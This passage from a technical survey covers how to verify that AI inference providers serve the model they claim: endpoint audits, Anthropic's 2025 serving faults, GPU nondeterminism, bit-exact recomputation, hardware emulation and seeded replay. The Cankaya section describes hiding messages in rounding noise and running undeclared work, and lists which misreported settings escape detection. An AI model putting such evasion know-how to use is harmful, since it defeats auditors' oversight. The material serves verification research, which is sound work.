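|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | July and August 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints at nine providers | Meta's weights at 32 and 16 bits | MMD test | 11 differed |
| Moonshot AI | 2025 | Vendors of Kimi K2 | A reference implementation | Tool-calling statistics | Some vendors only 61 to 72 per cent similar |
| Karvonen and colleagues | November 2025 | Five Llama 3.1 8B endpoints | Their own 16-bit copy | Replay of greedy responses | Two fitted their advertised precision, three were further off |
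| Zhang and colleagues | Published March 2026 | 24 endpoints at three resellers | The developers' own endpoints | Fingerprint and MMD test | 11 matched a different model |
| Bruckner | July 2026 | 34 pairs of providers, each pair serving one model | The other provider in the pair | Single-word fingerprint | 10 pairs diverged |
| Wu and colleagues | August 2026 | Six outside providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek's own endpoint | Average part of Ventor-QTest | All six differed |

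These results do not give an overall rate of cheating, because the auditors chose different kinds of provider and set different thresholds. A deviation from the reference can also be harmless, or even advertised by the provider.

### Providers of open-weight models

In the 2024 survey, Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four Llama models, Amazon Bedrock's for three, Groq's for two, and Fireworks' and Replicate's for one each. Every endpoint from Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed, as did the only one from Anyscale. Gao and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 1 per cent, so chance alone would produce about 0.3 failures among the 31 endpoints, far fewer than the 11 found.

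The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, with an MMD of 0.03 in both cases. The published samples point to different sampling settings rather than a different model. When asked three times to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time, while both varied in the samples from Meta's weights. A lower temperature or a stricter token filter could cause this repetition even with the right weights. The audit requested a temperature of 1 but could not check whether Perplexity applied it.

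Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the output: Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together used quantization. Together's endpoints passed anyway, so a pass did not mean full precision. (Percy Liang, one of the survey's authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

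In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and replayed about 500,000 tokens of each provider's output on their own copy of the model. For comparison, they also scored copies they had compressed to 8 and 4 bits. Groq's score was close to that of the 16-bit copy, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit copy, which is the precision it advertised. DeepInfra, Cerebras and Hyperbolic were further away. Groq and DeepInfra had the opposite results in 2024, when Groq's endpoint for the same model failed an audit and DeepInfra's passed.

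The chat template probably explains part of this reversal. DeepInfra and Cerebras used an older Llama template with an older system prompt. Gao and colleagues' reference used the older template too, so their test did not penalize DeepInfra for its formatting. Karvonen and colleagues think the template accounts for much of the gap at both providers, but they did not rerun the test with a matching one. They offer no explanation for Hyperbolic's score.

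Moonshot compared providers' tool calls, the structured requests a model outputs to have other software run a search or edit a file. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some providers' tool-calling behaviour was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference. These figures come from coarse statistics, so they do not show how many calls were wrong. They also depend on the provider's own software, which has to recognise and format each call, so a fault in that software could lower the score even if the model had the right weights.

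Moonshot has since built a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which also covers images, long reasoning and coding. Wu and colleagues say it needs 4,000 requests per endpoint. The test measures directly whether the service works, but a provider could learn to recognise its fixed questions.

Wu and colleagues' audit gave DeepSeek's own endpoint a score of about zero and other providers scores from 0.12 for DeepInfra to 0.57 for Aliyun. DigitalOcean scored 0.125, and four further batches scored between 0.121 and 0.148, so that result was not a brief lapse. DigitalOcean also had the worst single sequence in the other part of the test. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, its pass rate fell from 82.6 per cent on the quarter with the least model output to 13.6 per cent on the quarter with the most. Errors may build up over a long task, but long tasks are often harder anyway, and the gap between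 DigitalOcean and the comparison did not widen steadily with length.

### Routers and resellers

Bruckner compared providers serving the same model through OpenRouter, a router that passes each request to one of several providers. Bruckner counted a pair of providers as diverging if the distance between them exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. This low threshold shows only that the two providers were further apart than the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models, although Bruckner describes such providers as differing more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 served by Azure and by OpenAI differed by 0.392, less than the median distance between different models. The largest difference was 0.716, between Llama 3.2 3B served by Cloudflare and by Parasail. The comparison does not show which of the two was closer to the published weights.

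Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was almost indistinguishable from the open-weight Qwen3-235B. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. For comparison, a model with a documented DeepSeek base was between 0.268 and 0.308 from its three nearest DeepSeek relatives. The result suggests that Palmyra X5 is closely related to Qwen, but it does not show that customers who order Palmyra X5 are served a different model from the one Writer sells under that name.

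Some problems showed up in the metadata. Bruckner turned off optional reasoning, but 14 combinations of model and provider still sometimes returned a reasoning trace. Other endpoints charged for 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word.

The evidence against resellers is stronger, though it varies between endpoints. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model prepared questions and compares its answers with those of known models to find the nearest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one only loosely. In trials on endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one in 24 honest endpoints. But the trials included only three honest endpoints, too few to cover the ways a reseller might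 legitimately change the settings.

Some of the 11 mismatches do not look like attempts to save money. Four endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would have little to gain from that, so a routing mistake or a wrong match seems more likely. At two resellers, endpoints advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Their distances from it were 21 and 24, compared with 13 between the official GPT-5 and its own library entry. These endpoints did not behave like GPT-5, but it is much less certain that they ran GLM-4-9B.

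The match between one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing. The reseller's endpoint matched Qwen2.5-7B more closely than the official GPT-4o-mini matched its own entry, and the MMD test also rejected the endpoint on both sets of questions used for that model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.9 per cent on difficult science questions, against 44.6 per cent for the official GPT-4o-mini. It scored 3.3 per cent against 14.4 on competition mathematics, though a customer with easier tasks might never notice the swap.

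An endpoint could also match the right model and still perform badly. All three resellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed as that model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for Google's own service. The three services are run separately, so such similar drops may reflect a shared supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues say the cause cannot be established from the accuracy figures alone. One reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the MMD test on competition mathematics while scoring 40 percentage points below the official service on the same problems.

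These failures can affect research. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such resellers and found 187 papers that had used them, 116 of which were accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. In one test, they disguised harmful requests by flipping characters. Answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while answers from the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a safety study that used a reseller would have understated the risk.

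### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is a provider's own account of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic says all three were accidental.

The longest-running fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic then increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

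On 25 August, a configuration error on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The sampling fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. The model calculated probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, ran some of the operations at 32 bits. In a simplified case, the most likely token has a probability of 0.7012 at 32 bits, which rounds to 0.7031 at 16 bits. If one operation records 0.7031 as the highest probability and another selects tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least that high, no token qualifies and the most likely one is dropped.

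Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the code to fix the rounding problem. The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

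Users noticed the problems first. Complaints rose in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual ones until late in the month. Its benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on its live servers. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

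Anthropic kept revising its diagnosis after finding the first causes. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted a notice on 9 September that listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected by one of those faults.

The routing fault would have looked to a customer like deliberate substitution on a fraction of requests. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, an audit of 600 independent requests would have reached the wrong servers about five times, and with 16 per cent, about 96 times. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so one auditor could have seen many bad answers and another none. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers could not check that from the bad answers.

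### Causes, replies and the age of a finding

Anthropic could identify the causes because it had the code, the server records and the ability to reverse a change. Outside auditors had none of these. The Gao, Zhang and Wu audits flagged 28 endpoints in total, but none of the three papers confirms a cause for any of them. Karvonen and colleagues found a likely partial cause for two of the three providers whose results were unexplained by inspecting how those providers formatted prompts.

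Templates are therefore the best-documented source of false alarms, along with small formatting errors such as the missing space that caused one when the MMD test was run on a Hugging Face endpoint. Whether these results count as false alarms depends on what the provider promised. An outdated system prompt changes what the customer receives, so flagging it is a mistake only if the auditor concludes that the weights are wrong. The provider's promise also matters for precision. SiliconFlow's endpoint differed from the 16-bit reference, but SiliconFlow had advertised 8 bits.

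Caching could also mislead a test that repeats its questions, because replaying a stored answer makes the model look less random than it is. Bruckner checked for this by looking for identical answers that arrived unusually fast. Only 14 of 2,040 suspicious cells were fast for their model, and none was fast enough to suggest a stored answer.

Auditors have made little effort to hear from providers. Gao and colleagues told no provider before publication, and Bruckner ran no notification process. Zhang and colleagues avoided contacting the resellers because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved. That was a sensible precaution during the audit, but it gave the resellers no chance to explain or correct the results before publication.

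By the time someone reads an audit, the endpoint may have changed or disappeared. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while Gao and colleagues were collecting data. By October 2024, Together had switched to the newer Llama 3.1 template, so the reference from that summer no longer matched Together's prompts. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote their paper. The stray characters in Claude Opus 4.1's answers lasted only from 25 to 28 August, so a weekly audit could have missed them.

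## GPU kernels and bit-exact recomputation

A verifier who has the model's weights can rerun a request and check whether every number matches, rather than only compare distributions of text. If that worked reliably, the verifier would need no threshold and could check a logged request long after the provider had changed the endpoint. But the same service often produces different numbers when it runs the same request twice. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 distinct answers.

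### Why the order of addition matters

Models store most of their values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between two of them, and the usual tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 256. The result of a longer sum therefore depends on where the brackets go:

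(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. GPU kernels usually add in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits only when they store the result. Their errors are much smaller than they would be if the kernels added in 16 bits, but the order can still affect the result.

A language model does an enormous number of such additions. Each value in a matrix product is a sum of many products, and a GPU kernel can split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the results. The best way to split the work, called the tiling, depends on how much work there is. A provider's batch size changes as requests arrive and finish, so the tiling changes too.

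*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two processors. If there is only one row, the kernel gives half of it to each processor and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, the kernel can keep both processors busy without splitting any, so each processor adds whole rows from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. For a row containing 256, 1, 1 and 1, the first method gives 258 in bf16 and the second gives 256, so the row's sum depends on how many other rows are processed with it.

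### From a rounding error to a different answer

Rounding differences carry through the layers and slightly change the logits. This usually doesn't affect the text, because the top token's logit is far above the next one's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in the answers of three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. A gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the next one. But at about 1 per cent of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the top two tokens were almost equally likely.

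Switching to another type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063 when the models ran in bf16. A greedy choice flips if the change is larger than the gap and favours the runner-up. Cooper and colleagues estimate the probability of a flip at one token as

p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)]

where g is the gap, Δ is the change, and E averages over the changes they observed. The half is there because only one direction of change favours the runner-up. The chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is then 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at 0.3 per cent, for example, an answer of 500 tokens would change 78 per cent of the time. These predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

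Closer near-ties are proportionally rarer, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many flips, but only exact recomputation eliminates the flips entirely.

One changed token is enough to change the rest of the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again in batches of changing size. Most answers matched for the first hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. After an answer diverged, it rarely matched the original again for more than a few tokens.

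### Determinism and batch invariance

A computation can be repeatable in several senses, each stricter than the one before:

| Property | Change that leaves every bit the same |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Repeating the same computation on the same machine, with the same batch |
| Position invariance | Moving a request to another place in a batch of the same size |
| Batch invariance | Changing the size and contents of the batch |
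| Reproducibility across hardware | Moving to another type of GPU or processor |

Nearly all the GPU kernels in modern serving software are deterministic from run to run. The exceptions use atomic addition, in which parallel parts of a kernel add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Zhao and colleagues found that most standard kernels are also position-invariant, but few are batch-invariant. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab attribute the variation in hosted answers to this lack of batch invariance, since the load from other customers can change the batch size even when a customer repeats the same prompt.

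### What batch invariance costs

A batch-invariant kernel splits a sum the same way for every batch size. In the four-number example, it might always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when there are enough rows to keep both processors busy. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels, and the popular serving packages vLLM and SGLang now offer modes that use them or similar ones.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20 per cent in matrix products for the original versions, but Gond and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown. For one matrix product in Llama-3.1-8B, NVIDIA's standard library reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194. In their SGLang tests, the whole model generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole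 batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Across a range of workloads processed in bulk, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent with vLLM. DeepSeek, however, claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). All three groups have a stake in their figures, since Gond's and Zhao's teams propose alternatives and DeepSeek is describing its own product. Much of the difference probably comes from engineering effort. The slow matrix kernel in the test by Gond's team did not split long sums or use the GPU's newer features.

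A provider can also lose batch invariance by accident. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 131 published GPU kernels that AI agents had written. Of the 83 that process batches of independent inputs, 19 gave different results for the same input when the batch changed. One split each sum into a number of pieces that depended on the batch size. A kernel like this can pass the test developers normally use, which checks that its output is close enough to a reference.

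### Cheaper designs from 2026

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their occasional flips. The provider's software first generates a short run of tokens with the fast kernels. It then feeds them back through the model in a checking pass that always handles the same number of tokens, so its kernels always add in the same order and the result doesn't depend on the load. If the pass produces the same tokens, the software releases them to the customer. If a token differs, the software keeps the tokens before it, takes that token from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored internal values from fast generation with those from the checking pass, so that small differences cannot affect later tokens.

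Only requests that need determinism go through the check. When one of 11 requests needed it, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, about 2 per cent fewer than with no determinism. Checking longer runs of tokens is more efficient but wastes more work when a token flips. Gond and colleagues recomputed 6.8 per cent of tokens with runs of 32 and 46.4 per cent with runs of 256. They therefore check short runs from several requests together. The prototype pauses all requests during a check, including those that do not need it.

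Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids the checking pass by making every batch the same size. It processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of 256 slots, filling empty slots with dummy tokens. Because the batch size is fixed, CoRun needs only position-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result in any slot. On three large models, throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gains were smallest on a workload whose last few requests left most of the slots empty. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 slots. It therefore suits large evaluations better than public endpoints with little traffic.

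A proof and a short test support the claim that CoRun is deterministic. For each model, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts alone and then together, generating up to eight tokens per prompt. All the tokens and their log probabilities matched exactly. A rare token flip is unlikely to appear within eight tokens, but comparing log probabilities makes the test stricter because it would also detect rounding differences too small to change a token.

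LLM-42 and CoRun assume that the hardware stays the same. ReproFuse, from Cooper and colleagues, is designed to produce the same bits on different GPUs. It does matrix arithmetic on the GPU's general-purpose units, which follow a public standard for 32-bit arithmetic. It avoids tensor cores, which normally do this arithmetic on NVIDIA GPUs, because their rounding varies between generations. It also fixes the order of every sum according to the size of the matrices. In seven test cases, its matrix products were identical on the A100, L40S and H100.

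ReproFuse also greatly reduced differences in the generated text. In ordinary bf16, between 31 and 100 per cent of answers differed between at least two of the three GPU types, depending on the model and the benchmark. With ReproFuse, no answers differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and one answer (0.08 per cent) differed in the other. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention operation, which ReproFuse leaves to the standard software. The operations left to the standard software can also make the underlying numbers differ when the text is identical. With ReproFuse, the gap between the two highest logits matched bit for bit at 98.4 per cent of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6 per cent when either was compared with the H100. A verifier who used an A100 or L40S and required these numbers to match exactly would therefore still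 reject an honest provider that used an H100.

ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that also computes in 32 bits. But LayerCast is slow, and avoiding tensor cores gives up much of a modern GPU's computing speed.

### A definition that covers the whole engine

Besides varying the batch size, a serving system may split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes or reuse stored values from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism by its result. For a fixed model and configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and sampler state must get bit-identical logits at every output position that both reach.

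The existing deterministic modes met this standard on only some models. With Llama-3.1-8B, results from vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every test. With Gemma3-4B and the same attention software, they matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of 90 between different prompt chunks. Qin and colleagues do not call these failures bugs, because the modes were built for narrower purposes.

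They also compared the logits from decode with those from prefill, which replay uses, over the same text. In vLLM's default mode, the two matched exactly in 53 of 384 cases for Llama and 5 of 384 for Gemma. With ordinary software, replay therefore seldom reproduces the exact numbers that the provider computed during decode. A verifier can accept small differences, as tolerant replay does, or repeat the slower decode under the original conditions.

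Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, removes the difference. It fixes its kernels in advance and reuses stored values only after checking that the preceding tokens are identical. A machine-checked proof shows that scheduling and storage cannot change a request's logits, and a separate analysis shows that the kernels do the same operations in the same order in each setting. The guarantee depends on the compiler that translates the kernels for the GPU and on the link between the proof and the analysis. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but generated them more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

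The definition does not specify which model must run. Qin and colleagues point out that a system could meet it while producing different logits from the intended model. A provider could serve a compressed copy that is perfectly deterministic, and a verifier would notice only by recomputing the answer with the right weights.

### Recording the conditions instead

These designs all require the provider to change its serving software. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the provider leave its software unchanged and record the conditions of each run. He mainly intends this for checking agreements between rival countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists proof that outputs were generated as claimed among the goals of verification in that setting. Cankaya considers an adversary that cheats only when it is unlikely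 to be caught. If auditors have to tolerate unexplained rounding differences, this adversary could hide messages in them or run undeclared work alongside the declared requests.

Cankaya ran unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers on rented GPUs. He gave them long prompts, typically 10,000 tokens, and compared log probabilities and, where the software allowed it, internal values. In one experiment he ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products: two versions of the A100, the A40, two versions of the H100, the H200 and the L40S. On each GPU, the ten runs were bit-identical at all three batch sizes he tried.

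Cankaya also tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, at precisions from 16 bits down to 4. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and he ran several of those with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. The only differences he found between runs involved certain kernels for unpacking compressed weights. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B gave the same results every time with one such kernel, but not with another that used atomic addition. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied between runs, which he traced to the unpacking of its 4-bit weights.

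The results generally changed with the number of other requests in a batch, but never with the text of those requests. An auditor could therefore repeat a batch without seeing other customers' prompts, at least on the models tested. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect prefill either, because the software used the same kernels every time.

From these experiments Cankaya derives what the provider has to log:

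- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the provider serves
- the way the model is divided among GPUs, for prefill and for decode
- the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

Only the last of these normally changes while the service is running, and recording it adds one whole number per step. If a batch mixes prefill and decode, the provider must also log each request's stage and length. The list covers only the arithmetic, so checking the choice of tokens also requires the sampling settings and seed.

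A verifier also needs the exact text that the model read. Llama's default template includes the date, which had affected Gao and colleagues' audit. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the date in the prompts changed, and up to 37.6 per cent of answers appeared to differ between GPUs for that reason alone.

The provider can log a hash of a single set of values near the end of the computation, such as those for the last token at the last layer, instead of storing every internal value. Almost any earlier difference would change the hash. The verifier repeats the computation and passes the response if the hashes match, so the two parties don't have to agree on a tolerance for numerical differences.

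### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

The obvious way to recompute the hash is to use the same type of GPU. Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, so that the verifier doesn't need that GPU or have to trust its manufacturer's current products.

The emulator must reproduce how tensor cores round, which NVIDIA doesn't officially document but other researchers had worked out by experiment. On the A100, one step adds eight products to a running total. The hardware lines up all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off the bits that fall outside a 26-bit window and adds what is left. The emulator does the same using integer arithmetic. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials in their own way, so Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU's exponential instruction and saved the results in a 4-gigabyte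 table. The emulator must also add numbers in the same order as the original kernel. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library picks a kernel based on the matrix sizes, with no pattern that Cankaya could see, so he catalogued its choices.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. For the feed-forward block, which contains roughly half of the types of operation in each layer, the emulator matched every value on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPU used kernels from CUTLASS, an open NVIDIA collection. For the attention block, it matched all 71 million values he compared at a length of 4,000 tokens. It also matched a full pass through all 36 layers, though he reports this only for the A100.

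With cuBLAS, the library that ordinary PyTorch software uses, the emulator matched the A100 and L40S at every length in the main test, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On the H100, it matched from 250 tokens upwards. At 100 tokens, 37.9 per cent of the values in one matrix product differed because cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not cover.

These are strong results for one small model. Most leading models use a mixture of experts, which the emulator does not yet support. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found only types of arithmetic that he had already reproduced. The reported tests also process whole sequences at once, as prefill does, but most of a hosted response comes from decode, where the matrices have different shapes and cuBLAS may use other kernels.

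Cankaya gives no measured speed for the emulator. He argues that it can be slow because the verifier needs to check only a random sample. If a provider misreports a fraction f of its records, the chance that at least one of k sampled records exposes it is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a provider substitutes 10 per cent of its responses, a sample of 44 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one substituted response. If it substitutes 0.1 per cent, a sample of 3,200 has about a 96 per cent chance. The required sample size doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves.

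For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 average-length responses a day would take about three high-end server processors, and rechecking 32,000 very long ones would take about 275. The second estimate seems to assume that the processors run at peak speed. At the 60 per cent utilization he specifies, it would be about 460. He says both figures probably need multiplying by at least ten to allow for the emulation itself, so the range is from about 30 processors to several thousand. A regulator could afford the lower end, but the upper end is well above the "tens to hundreds" he mentions in his conclusions.

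### What rounding errors reveal about the setup

Different GPUs and kernels produce different rounding errors, so an exact match is evidence about the hardware and software as well as the weights. If a provider claims to use an A100 but uses an L40S, a recomputation for the A100 will give different bits. Cankaya suggests that a provider could be required to use kernels that are not batch-invariant, so that the batch size detectably changes the numbers.

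This works only if the verifier can reproduce the claimed setup exactly. Cankaya also tested replaying a response on a different type of GPU without emulation. He divided the difference caused by a wrongly reported setting by the difference caused by the change of GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means that the verifier can't distinguish the false report from the effect of changing the GPU.

| Wrongly reported setting | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode | Detectable |
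|---|---|---|---|
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 4-bit weight format | 26.7 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Kernel for unpacking 4-bit weights | 0.99 | 0.95 | No |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 | No |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not reported | No |

Approximate replay can therefore detect a different weight format but not extra requests in the batch. Those extra requests are among the things an arms-control inspector would most want to know about.

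An exact match doesn't show which setup a provider used if several setups produce the same bits. In Cankaya's tests, the H100 and H200 gave identical results, as did two successive versions of NVIDIA's software on the A100. Spreading the layers over one, two or four GPUs made no difference. The more reproducible a system is, the less its rounding errors reveal about its setup. Batch-invariant kernels keep those errors from depending on the batch size, and a complete version of ReproFuse would keep them from depending on the type of GPU.

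### Settling a dispute between two providers

Parties with different hardware can avoid emulation if they agree on the arithmetic beforehand. RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, is built to give the same bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains how. RepOps fixes the order of every sum, which makes it somewhat slower. When it computes a × b + c, it always rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, whereas some hardware would round only once. It treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so. It also calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how the work is divided.

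Which arithmetic rules are used matters less than whether the provider and verifier use the same ones. ReproFuse, for example, always rounds a × b + c once, after the addition. Rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition is also reproducible, but a provider using one rule would not match a verifier using the other. Integer surrogates avoid this problem because adding whole numbers involves no rounding.

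Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, and published the data and intermediate copies of the model so that anyone can recompute a training step and compare the result bit for bit. The same kind of arithmetic makes it possible to settle disputes about a model's answers through refereed delegation, which *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) applies to machine learning.

A customer gives the same request to two providers. If their answers agree, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, a referee finds the first operation on which the providers disagree, without repeating the whole computation. Each provider keeps a record of its intermediate results and can send a hash of its state after any step. Suppose the computation has eight steps, and the providers agree at the start but not at the end. The referee asks for their hashes after step 4. If these match, the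 disagreement began later, so the referee asks about step 6. If those differ, it asks about step 5. If the hashes after step 5 match, step 6 is the first step on which the providers disagree.

Each round halves the number of steps in question, so a computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The referee then runs the single disputed operation on inputs that both providers accept and sees which of them was wrong. A modest machine is enough for this, because one operation is a tiny part of the whole computation. Without reproducible arithmetic, however, the search would often end at a harmless rounding difference between two honest providers.

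The procedure needs at least one of the two providers to be honest. If both use the same compressed model, or agree on the same false answer, there is no dispute to settle. The customer also has to pay for the computation twice, but could save money by duplicating only a random sample of requests.

Both providers need the full weights, and the referee needs the weights used in the disputed operation and evidence that they belong to the claimed model. For an open-weight model, a customer could hire a second provider from the many that already serve it. For a closed model, the developer would have to give its weights to an independent party. Otherwise, the company whose claim is in question would also control the second copy.

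## Replaying a response with a shared random seed

Bit-exact recomputation works only when the verifier can reproduce the provider's hardware and software exactly. Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), a method from Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates small rounding differences but removes the variation caused by choosing tokens at random. The provider and the verifier use the same sampling seed, so they add the same random numbers to their logits. If the provider ran the claimed model, the verifier should get the same token nearly every time, and most mismatches should occur where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores after the random numbers are added.

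### Gumbel-Max sampling

Adding Gumbel noise to every logit and taking the largest total is called Gumbel-Max sampling. The software makes each noise value from a random number u between 0 and 1:

g = −ln(−ln u)

With noise of this shape, token i wins with probability

P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

This is the probability that the model gives the token at temperature T. The documentation of another serving engine, Modular's *gumbel_sampling_gpu*, also describes the procedure as mathematically equivalent to ordinary sampling. If two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and the temperature is 1, the sampler picks the first 62 per cent of the time and the second 38 per cent.

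The noise depends on the seed and not on the logits, so a verifier who knows the seed and the noise generator can recreate the noise without seeing any of the provider's internal values.

### Scoring a response

The verifier needs the prompt, the returned tokens, the seed and the sampling settings. It feeds the prompt and response through the reference deployment in one prefill pass, applies the same top-k and top-p filters, and recreates the noise. At each position, it calculates how far the provider's token, c, falls short of the verifier's own winner:

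score = max over i of (ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T · g_c)

The verifier computes the logits ℓ at each position from the tokens that the provider returned, so one differing token doesn't lead the verifier to a different answer. The score is zero when both sides choose the same token.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and three tokens are in contention:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider returns it |
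|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 0 |
| B | 4.90 | 0.28 | 5.18 | 0.02 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.70 |

Rounding can explain B. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, changing the GPU typically moved the gap between the top two logits by 0.063, which is more than enough to put B ahead. Putting C ahead would take a far larger error.

Without the seed, the verifier would learn much less from the same tokens. The model gives A a probability of 51 per cent, B 46 per cent and C 2.5 per cent, so an honest provider would return C about once in every 40 positions like this. With this seed, it should never return C. Another seed might rule out B as well. If B's noise were −1.00, its total would be 3.90, which is 1.30 below the highest total, although its probability would still be 46 per cent.

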